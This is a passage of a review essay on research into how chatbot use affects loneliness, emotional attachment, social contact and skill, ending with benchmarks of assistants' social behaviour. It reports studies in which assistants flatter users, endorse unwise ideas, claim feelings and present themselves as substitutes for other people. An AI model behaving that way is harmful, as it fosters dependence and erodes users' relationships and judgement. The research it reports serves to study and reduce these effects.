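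People who wanted company at the start were more likely to see Replika as humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships, which they mostly thought were positive. Guingrich and Graziano looked at participants with poorer mental health, more loneliness or lower self-esteem, and found no sign that the chatbot affected them more.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

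The randomised comparisons showed only tiny differences. People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed (regression coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03, on a scale from 1 to 4) and slightly less emotionally dependent (−0.07 and −0.11, on a scale from 1 to 5). Personal topics made people slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than a free choice of topic did. Even these comparisons aren't fully randomised, because the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting. The voices led people to chat for longer, so the adjustment removes part of their effect.

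The trial's best-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, socialised less and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign people to spend more or less time chatting. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but somebody whose relationship ended in the second week might still have become lonelier and chatted more as a result.

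On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### A small group of heavy users

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,539 people joined that trial, so its results describe the 39% who kept going for a month. People who became bored or upset may have been among those who left.

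The same paper, led by OpenAI staff, also examines how people use ChatGPT without an assigned daily task. The team ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to detect emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. They focused on about 6,000 people who were among the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day.

Even in this group, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The cues appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations. Over periods of up to three months, most users' rates stayed level or fell, while a few users' rates kept rising. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the assistant or events in the users' lives had caused those increases.

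Serious harm to a small group can barely change the average. Suppose an assistant makes 2% of its users lonelier by a full standard deviation, a large change for each of them, and doesn't affect anyone else. Average loneliness would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations. None of these trials could reliably detect that, although 2% of ChatGPT's users would be millions of people.

### Flattering assistants

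*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) looked at the assistant's attitude to the user, whereas the trials so far compared using AI with not using it, or compared voices and topics. Its five studies involved 3,075 people in total and used versions of GPT-4o with different instructions.

In the first study, people said they wanted emotional support and validation from friends and family much more than from AI. In the second, a sycophantic assistant provided more of both than a neutral one. In the third, after one conversation with the sycophantic assistant, people expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (0.26 SD).

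The fourth study was a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those in the AI groups had twelve conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant. Many of these matters involved something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Another group had no assigned assistant.

By the end, people who used the sycophantic assistant were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from those close to them. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than for people who used the neutral assistant. They also rated their real-world social interactions as less satisfying, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

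The lower satisfaction is the most worrying result, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. It was an exploratory outcome, and three of the four main outcomes showed no significant effect: how understood people felt by other humans, their intellectual humility, and how favourably they rated themselves. Time spent with others didn't change either. The researchers asked about social satisfaction during the three weeks, when the group without an assistant wasn't surveyed. The 0.19-point difference is therefore between two assistants, and it's unclear whether flattery made people less satisfied or the neutral assistant made them more so.

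The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks even though the software erased the conversation history after every session. A company therefore couldn't expect to prevent this kind of attachment just by switching off memory.

In the fifth study, 500 new participants tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who picked it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. But each trial conversation lasted only three exchanges, so these choices reflect first impressions.

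### Warm assistants

What people like at first is a poor guide to what they like after a month. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by varying how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed personal interest in the user.

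To control the dose, they used a steering vector, which is a set of numbers that strengthens a particular trait when added to a model's internal activations. If h is the model's normal activation and v is the steering vector, the altered model uses

h + λv

in place of h. Setting λ to 0 leaves the model as it was, +1 makes it very relationship-seeking, and −1 makes it cold and formal. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to five settings of λ and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

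In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more. Attachment was more persistent. On average, people with relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month even as they felt less understood. They also became 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship.

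Most of the growth in sadness came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access. This sadness isn't necessarily unhealthy, since people also feel sad when a holiday or a course ends. The greater interest in future companionship is stronger evidence of a lasting change, because it didn't appear in a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

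The effects peaked at a λ of about 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 corresponded to a λ of 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to the cold end. An ordinary assistant can therefore have much of this effect without being designed as a companion.

Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks with a relationship-seeking model made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 SD) than those assigned to discuss politics, but the political conversations may have helped people rather than the emotional ones harming them. Compared with people in a separate study who had only one conversation, the politics group was better off and the emotional group was about the same. That comparison is only suggestive, because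 people weren't randomly assigned between the two studies.

### Is "addiction" the right word?

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but addicted people may keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern by tracking each person's ratings over the month. They measured wanting by people's sadness at the end of conversations.

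| | Liked the AI more over time | Liked the AI less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted it more | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Didn't want it more | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Over the study, 23% of people came to want the AI more while liking it less. Random variation alone would produce this pattern in some people, because the study measured sadness only once a week and each person's trend rests on about four answers. The comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern. When people also talked about emotional topics, there was one extra person for every 11.

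This is evidence of a tendency that resembles one part of addiction, but it doesn't show that those people were addicted, which would normally involve continuing despite serious harm. The dose results don't fit addiction well either, because a very warm model produced less attachment than a moderately warm one, while stronger doses of a drug usually increase dependence. Kirk and colleagues suggest that displacement may be a better description, meaning that conversations with AI take time people could have spent on something healthier.

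How readily people stopped using chatbots also counts against calling them addictive. Four weeks after the Replika trial, only 22% of the chatbot group who answered the follow-up survey had continued using it, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 81% of those in the two-week group who finished went the full two weeks without AI. These people had agreed to stop in return for money, and the Replika users hadn't chosen the app for themselves, so neither group represents people who are already deeply attached. But if chatbots were highly addictive for most people, more of the participants would probably have struggled to stop.

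Attachment itself is easier to produce. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to use an assistant for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others carried on as usual. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the active group. But according to Guingrich and Graziano's account of the results, dependency didn't increase, and the active group came to like spending time with other people more.

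Attachment may also transfer quite easily from one chatbot to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a new, generic chatbot to 110 people who already had an AI companion. By the third week, participants' perceptions of the new chatbot had moved significantly closer to their perceptions of their own companion. People who have never had an AI companion might respond differently.

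Most of these studies measured attachment, and calling it addiction would overstate their findings. They don't rule out addiction in a small minority of users, because month-long studies that recruit from the general public are unlikely to include many people in crisis, and the researchers monitor those they do include.

### How loneliness and use can each cause the other

Lonely people have a reason to turn to chatbots, which do seem to provide some relief. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. Kirk and colleagues also found that relationship-seeking models improved people's mood right after a conversation, though the benefit shrank over the month. These findings are compatible with the lack of longer-term benefit, since chatbots could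 relieve loneliness in the moment and still leave people worse off after a few months if they replace time with other people.

If chatbot use then reduces contact with other people, loneliness and use could reinforce each other. A simple model of this has two equations:

loneliness at the next survey = a × loneliness now + b × chatbot use now

chatbot use at the next survey = c × chatbot use now + d × loneliness now

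Here a and c describe how persistent each one is. If b is positive, chatbot use makes people lonelier, and if d is positive, loneliness makes people use chatbots more. Both can be true without a dramatic spiral. For example, if b is 0.2 and d is 0.3, a one-point rise in loneliness would raise chatbot use by 0.3 points at the next survey, which would add 0.06 points of loneliness at the survey after that.

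Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

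In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls it intuitive that lonelier people turn to AI, but finds it more surprising that this may make them lonelier still. That second effect is less certain, since it appeared on only one of the two measures. The broader measure, which didn't show it, is more stable and may be slow to register a real change, or the single question that did show it may have reflected a temporary mood. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution. A third factor, such as a bereavement or a move to a new city, could also raise both loneliness and chatbot use.

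Surveys that question people only once can't show whether chatbots harm lonely people or whether lonely people, who tend to have lower well-being anyway, seek out chatbots. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. People with fewer close relationships were more likely to use it mainly for companionship, and those who did so reported lower well-being. Either explanation could account for these results. When *Nature Human Behaviour* published the survey, Stanford HAI covered it under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which suggests the first explanation.

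For *Living with AI Companions*, much the same team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) questioned 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. People who had used it intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship and confide in it more a year later, even after the researchers accounted for how much they had done both at the start.

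The link with well-being was much weaker. How intensively people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct association with their well-being a year later. There was a very small indirect association through time spent with others in person. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.15). Multiplying these gives an indirect association of roughly −0.02 SD.

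Even that small figure doesn't show which came first, because the researchers measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same survey. Somebody might see fewer people because of a chatbot, or use a chatbot because they see fewer people. The results of the two Character.AI studies also conflict on one point. People who used chatbots more intensively overall reported higher well-being in the one-time survey but lower well-being in the follow-up. Different statistical adjustments may explain the conflict, but it's still a good reason not to rely heavily on either result.

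### How the findings fit together

Zhao and colleagues found that people saw more of others when they gave up AI, while Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic assistant had no effect on time spent with others. These results don't conflict, because Ibrahim and colleagues compared the sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that people used just as often. If both assistants reduced human contact equally, the comparison would show no difference.

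If that's right, a less flattering assistant might leave people more satisfied with their friends but wouldn't lead them to see those friends more often. A helpful and completely honest assistant could still replace a call to a relative about a recipe. Better training might even make this more common, since people have less reason to ask anyone else when the assistant's answers are good.

The evidence of harm is weakest for well-being. Zhao and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues, and Ibrahim and colleagues all looked for effects on general well-being or mood over two to four weeks, and none found overall harm from using an assistant or from the assistant being warm or sycophantic. It would be wrong to conclude from this evidence that assistants make the typical user unhappy, but it's reasonable to claim that they can slightly reduce human contact and that a warm style makes people more attached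 without making them noticeably better off.

Nobody yet knows whether these small effects grow, level off or disappear over several years. Only the year-long studies could begin to answer this, and they are observational. Most of these experiments also used GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, which are far less capable than the assistants people use in late 2026.

### What one transcript would have shown

A reviewer who read a single conversation would have seen almost none of this. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, a typical transcript from before the break might have shown a user asking which laptop to buy and getting a useful reply. The reviewer could not have told from it that the user might otherwise have asked a colleague, or that they had been asking colleagues less for a year.

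The sycophantic assistant is a partial exception. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where agreement could be unwise, so a careful reviewer would sometimes have seen the assistant endorse a bad idea. But the reviewer wouldn't have seen that users increasingly preferred the assistant's advice or were less satisfied with other people. The researchers found these changes only by questioning participants repeatedly.

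Kirk and colleagues kept λ the same for each person throughout the month, so the model was just as warm in the twentieth conversation as in the first. A reviewer reading those two transcripts might have objected to the model's claims of having feelings, but couldn't have learned from either one that the user had come to enjoy the conversations less and would miss them more.

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, reading transcripts could even have misled a reviewer. The text version of ChatGPT was more empathetic than either voice version. It reminded people of the value of human connection in about 23% of its messages and suggested social activities in about 15%, both more often than the voice versions did. A reviewer would probably have rated it the healthiest of the three, but its users were the most emotionally dependent after the researchers adjusted for time spent.

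## Does relying on an assistant weaken skill and judgement?

An assistant can harm someone even if every answer it gives is correct. A student who pastes each week's maths homework into it may get the right solution every time and still fail the exam for lack of practice. The student wanted those answers, and the company's rules allow them. Emotional and social dependence sometimes leave traces in a conversation, such as excessive flattery, but skill can fade without any flaw in the answers. Better answers could make this worse by leaving the student nothing to correct.

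Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave fraction problems to people recruited online and randomly chose some to have GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each solution. After about a dozen problems, they removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more. In the first experiment, people who'd had the assistant solved 57% of these last problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

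That experiment excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by copying the assistant's answers. A second experiment screened everyone before the assistant was available, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with no significant difference in how often people skipped problems. A third, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 13 points. The harm appears real, but sessions lasted only about 15 minutes and the test came straight afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some people may simply have stopped trying once the assistant was taken away.

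### How delegation can lead to more delegation

Relying on an assistant for a skill can become self-reinforcing. A person who hands over a task gets less practice, then loses ability or confidence. The next task seems harder to do alone, so they hand over more. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who see tasks finished in seconds come to expect that speed, which makes their own work feel slow. People who rarely work alone also don't find out what they're capable of.

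This doesn't have to end with the person losing the skill completely. In a simple invented model, s is skill on a scale from 0 to 1, r is how fast practice builds it and f is how fast it fades. For someone who does every task alone,

change in s = r(1 − s) − fs,

and skill levels off at r / (r + f). Now suppose the person does only a share s of the tasks, so that they delegate more as their skill falls. Then

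change in s = rs(1 − s) − fs,

and skill levels off at 1 − f/r, or at zero if f is at least as large as r. With r at 0.2 and slow forgetting (f = 0.02), the two levels are 0.91 and 0.90, so delegation hardly matters. With fast forgetting (f = 0.15), they are 0.57 and 0.25.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) fits a more detailed model to existing findings and estimates forgetting rates that differ about 25-fold between kinds of skill. It places calculators in the range where people lose little skill. But the model assumes that tools erode skill, so a good fit doesn't confirm that they do.

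Some experimental evidence supports the first links in the loop. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once help was removed. There is less evidence that weaker skill then leads people to delegate more. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey in which the share of people who treated AI as a tool for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. The loop could explain this rise, but so could improvements in the assistants.

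### Failing to learn, forgetting, and sensible delegation

A trainee who never learns to read a scan has a different problem from a specialist who slowly forgets how. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the specialist's case. Each decision to delegate may be reasonable, but together they erode a skill the person already had. Deskilling should be easier to notice than a failure to learn, because the specialist has earlier results on record to compare with and the trainee doesn't. It should also be easier to fix, because the specialist can start practising again.

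Much delegation causes neither problem. A novelist who lets an assistant format invoices may forget how to do it and be no worse off. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing Against Deskilling* that delegation harms learning when a person hands over the work that the task was meant to make them practise.

A skill is generally worth practising if the person will need it when no assistant is available, to check the assistant's work, or to learn something harder. A pupil who will soon start algebra has reason to practise fractions, while a retired accountant may not. People will also have less need to check assistants' work as assistants make fewer mistakes, so delegation that is careless today could be sensible in a few years.

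### Pupils and programmers

The best-known trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared students who practised maths with only their textbooks and notes, students who also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and students who had a tutor version that gave hints written by teachers. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

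Students using the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without the chatbot. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the tutor group solved 127% more practice problems and then did about as well on the test as students without AI. Because this was a randomised trial, the chatbot very likely caused the lower scores. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have concluded that both versions were helping.

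*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 52 programmers, most of them with at least four years' experience. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library new to them. Half had an assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the assistant group scored 4.15 points lower (0.74 SD). They hadn't completed the tasks significantly faster either. The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions, probably because the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what was wrong, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

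Shen and Tamkin, who did this work with the AI company Anthropic, watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
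| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Took its code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so the results don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. More curious or more capable programmers may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern, but their participants also chose how to use the assistant. In their second experiment, 61% of people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. These people solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints.

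### Why some trials find that AI helps

Other randomised trials found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test taken straight afterwards without it. A week later they were 0.21 SD ahead, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Some of the immediate gain probably came from rule-breaking during the test, which was more common in the AI group, but nobody broke the rules in the second session.

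Contractor and Reyes also averaged 14 other experiments and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests taken without AI. This rules out the claim that using AI always makes people learn less, but the average mixes ordinary chatbots with specially designed tutors, so it doesn't show that any given assistant is safe for learners. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) likewise found no harm once researchers took the AI away, and less educated participants kept a modest benefit, though the follow-up came immediately after the task.

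Study time probably explains much of the disagreement. Both groups of undergraduates spent about 33 minutes on the topic, but those with AI wrote less and read more, putting the time they saved back into learning. Outside a laboratory, many people use an assistant so that they can stop sooner. Contractor and Reyes cite research by Strömberg and colleagues on Chinese secondary students, in which the drop in exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long as their classmates scored the same.

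*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in millions of exercises on a commercial maths platform, over almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. The study wasn't randomised, but it compared problems that students can easily hand to a chatbot with ones they can't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. A general decline in effort would probably have affected both kinds of problem and both kinds of work alike.

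People are also poor judges of how AI affects their own ability, and those who overestimate their skill have little reason to practise. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game with an assistant and then without it. Those who did better with it tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). When playing alone, the assisted players as a group had no reliable advantage over people who had never had the assistant, but they rated their own unassisted play as more successful.

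### Doctors who had used AI for three months

The main evidence that experienced people lose skills comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It encourages the same kind of reliance as a chat assistant. The software was switched on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could check how well the doctors did without it.

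In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, on days without the software, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients. Anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper arguing that deskilling is an overlooked risk, describes the colonoscopies as randomly assigned, but the random assignment applies only to the comparison between days with and without the software.

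Quite a lot changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colon cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have worked faster. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long each examination took. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as would be expected if those high rates were partly luck.

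The results with the software are also hard to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when using it, compared with 28.4% earlier without it. Either they lost so much skill in three months that the software couldn't make up for it, or the later patients were different. The doctors had an average of 27 years' experience, so a difference in patients seems at least as likely. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient, which matters more for preventing cancer, barely changed.

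The review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the study "a contested first signal", which seems fair. A study by Okumura and colleagues offers evidence on the other side, and an editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, treats its results as reassuring about long-term use of such software. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to use the software for several months and others to go without, then have both groups examine similar patients unaided.

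### Hints instead of answers

If skill fades because the assistant does the work, the obvious remedy is an assistant that makes the user do it. It might ask what the user has tried, point out the first mistake or give only one step. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer learning modes that work roughly like this.

In the Turkish trial, hints removed most of the harm but didn't produce a gain. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which all learners used the same tool but some were randomly steered away from plain answers. In four of them, including the Turkish trial, the steered learners scored higher on later tests than the rest. The gains ranged from about 0.13 SD for requiring students to take notes to 0.78 SD for a structured sequence of prompts. In another experiment, students learned no more from a tutor that guided them step by step than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the last,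 written advice stopped some students from pasting in questions but didn't improve their exam results.

The most encouraging result comes from a semester-long trial of 7,200 students, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026). University teachers designed AI tools for their own courses, and the classes that got them first were chosen at random. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 SD, though the plausible range is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59. The teachers built practice questions and role-playing exercises as well as hint-giving tutors, among other things, so it's unclear from the trial which of them worked. One teacher rewrote the instructions several times and still couldn't stop the tool from giving away answers. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions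 test, gained as much from AI tutors as from human tutors.

Another approach is to leave the answers available and show people how they're using them. Maier and colleagues had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave guidance by default and full answers on request. Between exercises, some saw a message about how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their skills. The message roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer and raised the odds of success on a later test without AI by about 50%, which would turn an even chance of getting a question right into about 60%. Awarding more points for using less help made no detectable difference. A reminder is easy to add and leaves people free to choose, but this was a single online experiment, and people may learn to ignore a message they see every day.

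### Why people may still choose answers

Hints take more time and effort than answers, and the user may not need the skill they build until much later. Someone with a deadline tonight may reasonably want the answer. Maier and colleagues cite research showing that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more reliant on the system, and that users get around the restrictions when an unrestricted assistant is available. A company that made hints compulsory might therefore lose the students it meant to protect. Whether it does depends on competition as well as on the assistant's design.

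Employers have a similar reason to prefer answers. In the experiment by Shen and Tamkin, the programmers who had the assistant write everything finished in 19.5 minutes, compared with about 23 for those without AI. An employer benefits from the faster work immediately. The problem comes later, when somebody has to fix code they don't understand, and by then the programmer may work for another firm.

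Students may not rate the better tool more highly either. In the trial across 19 universities, students learned more, but their course evaluations and recorded engagement didn't measurably improve. A university that judged the tools by those numbers would have had no reason to keep them.

A developer who wants to protect skills also runs into the fasting-plan problem, since a pupil and an engineer may paste in the same equation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) counts it as harmful when an assistant completes a student's task without teaching them anything. Developers can label this behaviour and train against it, but only when the assistant knows that the user is a student and the task is meant for practice. A teacher who sets up a tool for one course already knows both.

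Teachers and employers can also change how much people gain by delegating to an assistant, for example by testing them without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Practice that looked more AI-assisted was associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. The contests may select people who already use AI well, so this doesn't show that a supervised test changes anyone's habits. It suggests that such a test can distinguish people who used AI to learn from those who used it to avoid learning, even when their assisted work looks the same.

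## Why do rules and training miss slow harm, and could models be trained on long-term outcomes?

A content filter checks one message, and a reward model scores one response. Dependence and lost skill develop over a whole history of use, which neither one evaluates.

Suppose each session makes a user 0.5% more reliant on an assistant. Nobody could notice that in any one session, but if the increases compound, the user will be 1.005^200, or about 2.7, times as reliant after 200 sessions as at the start.

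The 0.5% is invented, and the result depends on the compounding. If each session instead adds 0.5% of the starting level, reliance only doubles. If 2% of the added reliance also wears off between sessions, total reliance levels off about 25% above the start. Users in these three cases look the same after one session, so even a perfect measurement of that session wouldn't show which of them would become too reliant.

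### What the training objective leaves out

Developers who train on individual responses look for the model that maximises the average of

r(x, y),

where x is the conversation so far, y is the response and r is the reward model's score. To maximise a user's welfare over n sessions, they would need something more like the average of

W(u₁) + W(u₂) + … + W(uₙ), where uₜ₊₁ = F(uₜ, xₜ, yₜ, eₜ).

uₜ is the user's state at session t, including their friendships, skills and habits, and W is how good that state is for them. F describes how the state changes by the next session, given what the user writes (x), what the assistant writes (y) and everything else that happens in the user's life (e).

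The first formula leaves out the user's state, later sessions, and how a response changes the person who reads it. Its score r reflects which response people prefer, and that is only a rough guide to W. The formula also treats the prompt x as given, although Li, Jiang and Liu point out that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a love interest's mixed signals mean anything. An annotator could reasonably prefer the comforting answer, that the other person is probably just busy, because it may well be true and kind. But when the assistant repeats that answer for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation, and no single comparison between answers penalises that delay.

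A company could instead write a rule about the user's history, such as a limit on how often the assistant gives reassurance. But the same limit would apply to someone who is avoiding a decision and someone having a terrible month.

### Trajectory neglect

Li, Jiang and Liu attribute trajectory neglect, the tendency to underestimate harms that build up over a history of use, partly to practical problems. A company can reproduce a dangerous answer and assign it to a team to fix, but it can't do that with a gradual loss of confidence. Researchers measuring slow harm also have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a length of time. If they search many subgroups for a harmed minority, they may find harms that aren't real.

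Li and colleagues warn against inferring that an assistant is safe for prolonged use because reviewers found nothing unacceptable in a sample of its answers. Sampling longer conversations doesn't help if the reviewers still label only the last answer. The warning seems right whatever the size of the harm. The claim that people underestimate slow harm is harder to support, since nobody can show that an estimate is too low until someone has measured the actual harm. The trials described earlier found mostly small average effects over a few weeks.

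Li and colleagues say that repeated use isn't harmful in itself. People learn through repetition, and a good assistant should change its users, for example by making them more confident. They cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others and little difference for the rest. Anyone who claims that an assistant causes slow harm therefore has to name the bad outcome and show that use contributed to it. A blanket limit on use would also take help away from people who benefit.

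### Training against warning signs

Developers may not need the whole history if the behaviour that causes the harm is visible in single replies. An assistant might discourage someone from confiding in a friend, claim to understand them better than anyone else, or try to prolong a chat that has reached a natural end. Annotators can label these behaviours, so developers can train against them. This is the strongest argument for fixing slow harm through training, and there is good evidence that the behaviours themselves can change quickly.

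*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages. About a third were real messages to ChatGPT, and the rest were versions that language models had rewritten to make bad replies more likely. A judge model checked the replies for nine kinds of behaviour, including flattery, claims to have feelings, and offering the assistant as a substitute for other people. The lowest violation rate of any model fell from 27.2% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 to 13.8% for Grok 4.7 in September.

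Those two models come from different companies, so the halving doesn't describe any one developer's progress. OpenAI's rate fell from 27.2% to 19.2% with GPT-6 Astra. The rate across three Claude Opus models changed little between February and September, from 30.8% to 28.6%. xAI went from the worst rate (67.3%, for Grok 3) to the best in 19 months.

The opening messages had been public since May, so developers could have trained on them. But Huang and colleagues kept another 229 conversations private, each with two to five user messages, and Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra did best on those too. The improvement therefore seems real, but it's incomplete. Grok 4.7 still broke at least one rule in 39% of the private conversations, compared with 32% for the opening messages. Part of that difference is because longer conversations contain more replies that can go wrong.

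Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason didn't reduce its violations. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the failures come from how developers shape a model's social behaviour, and that having the model think more before it replies won't solve them. If they're right, training is the right place to intervene. The violation rates are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use, because the team selected messages that had already made older models misbehave.

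The ImpactBench project is much broader. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran 48,540 conversations of up to six turns with ten models, using another model to play a user who pushed for a bad response. They scored 809 desirable and harmful kinds of behaviour. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%.

The models differed far more in avoiding harm (from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra) than in being helpful (from 59.2% to 75.1%). This suggests that developers have a lot of room to improve. However, the models that avoided harm best also tended to be the most helpful, so general quality may explain some of the difference in avoiding harm.

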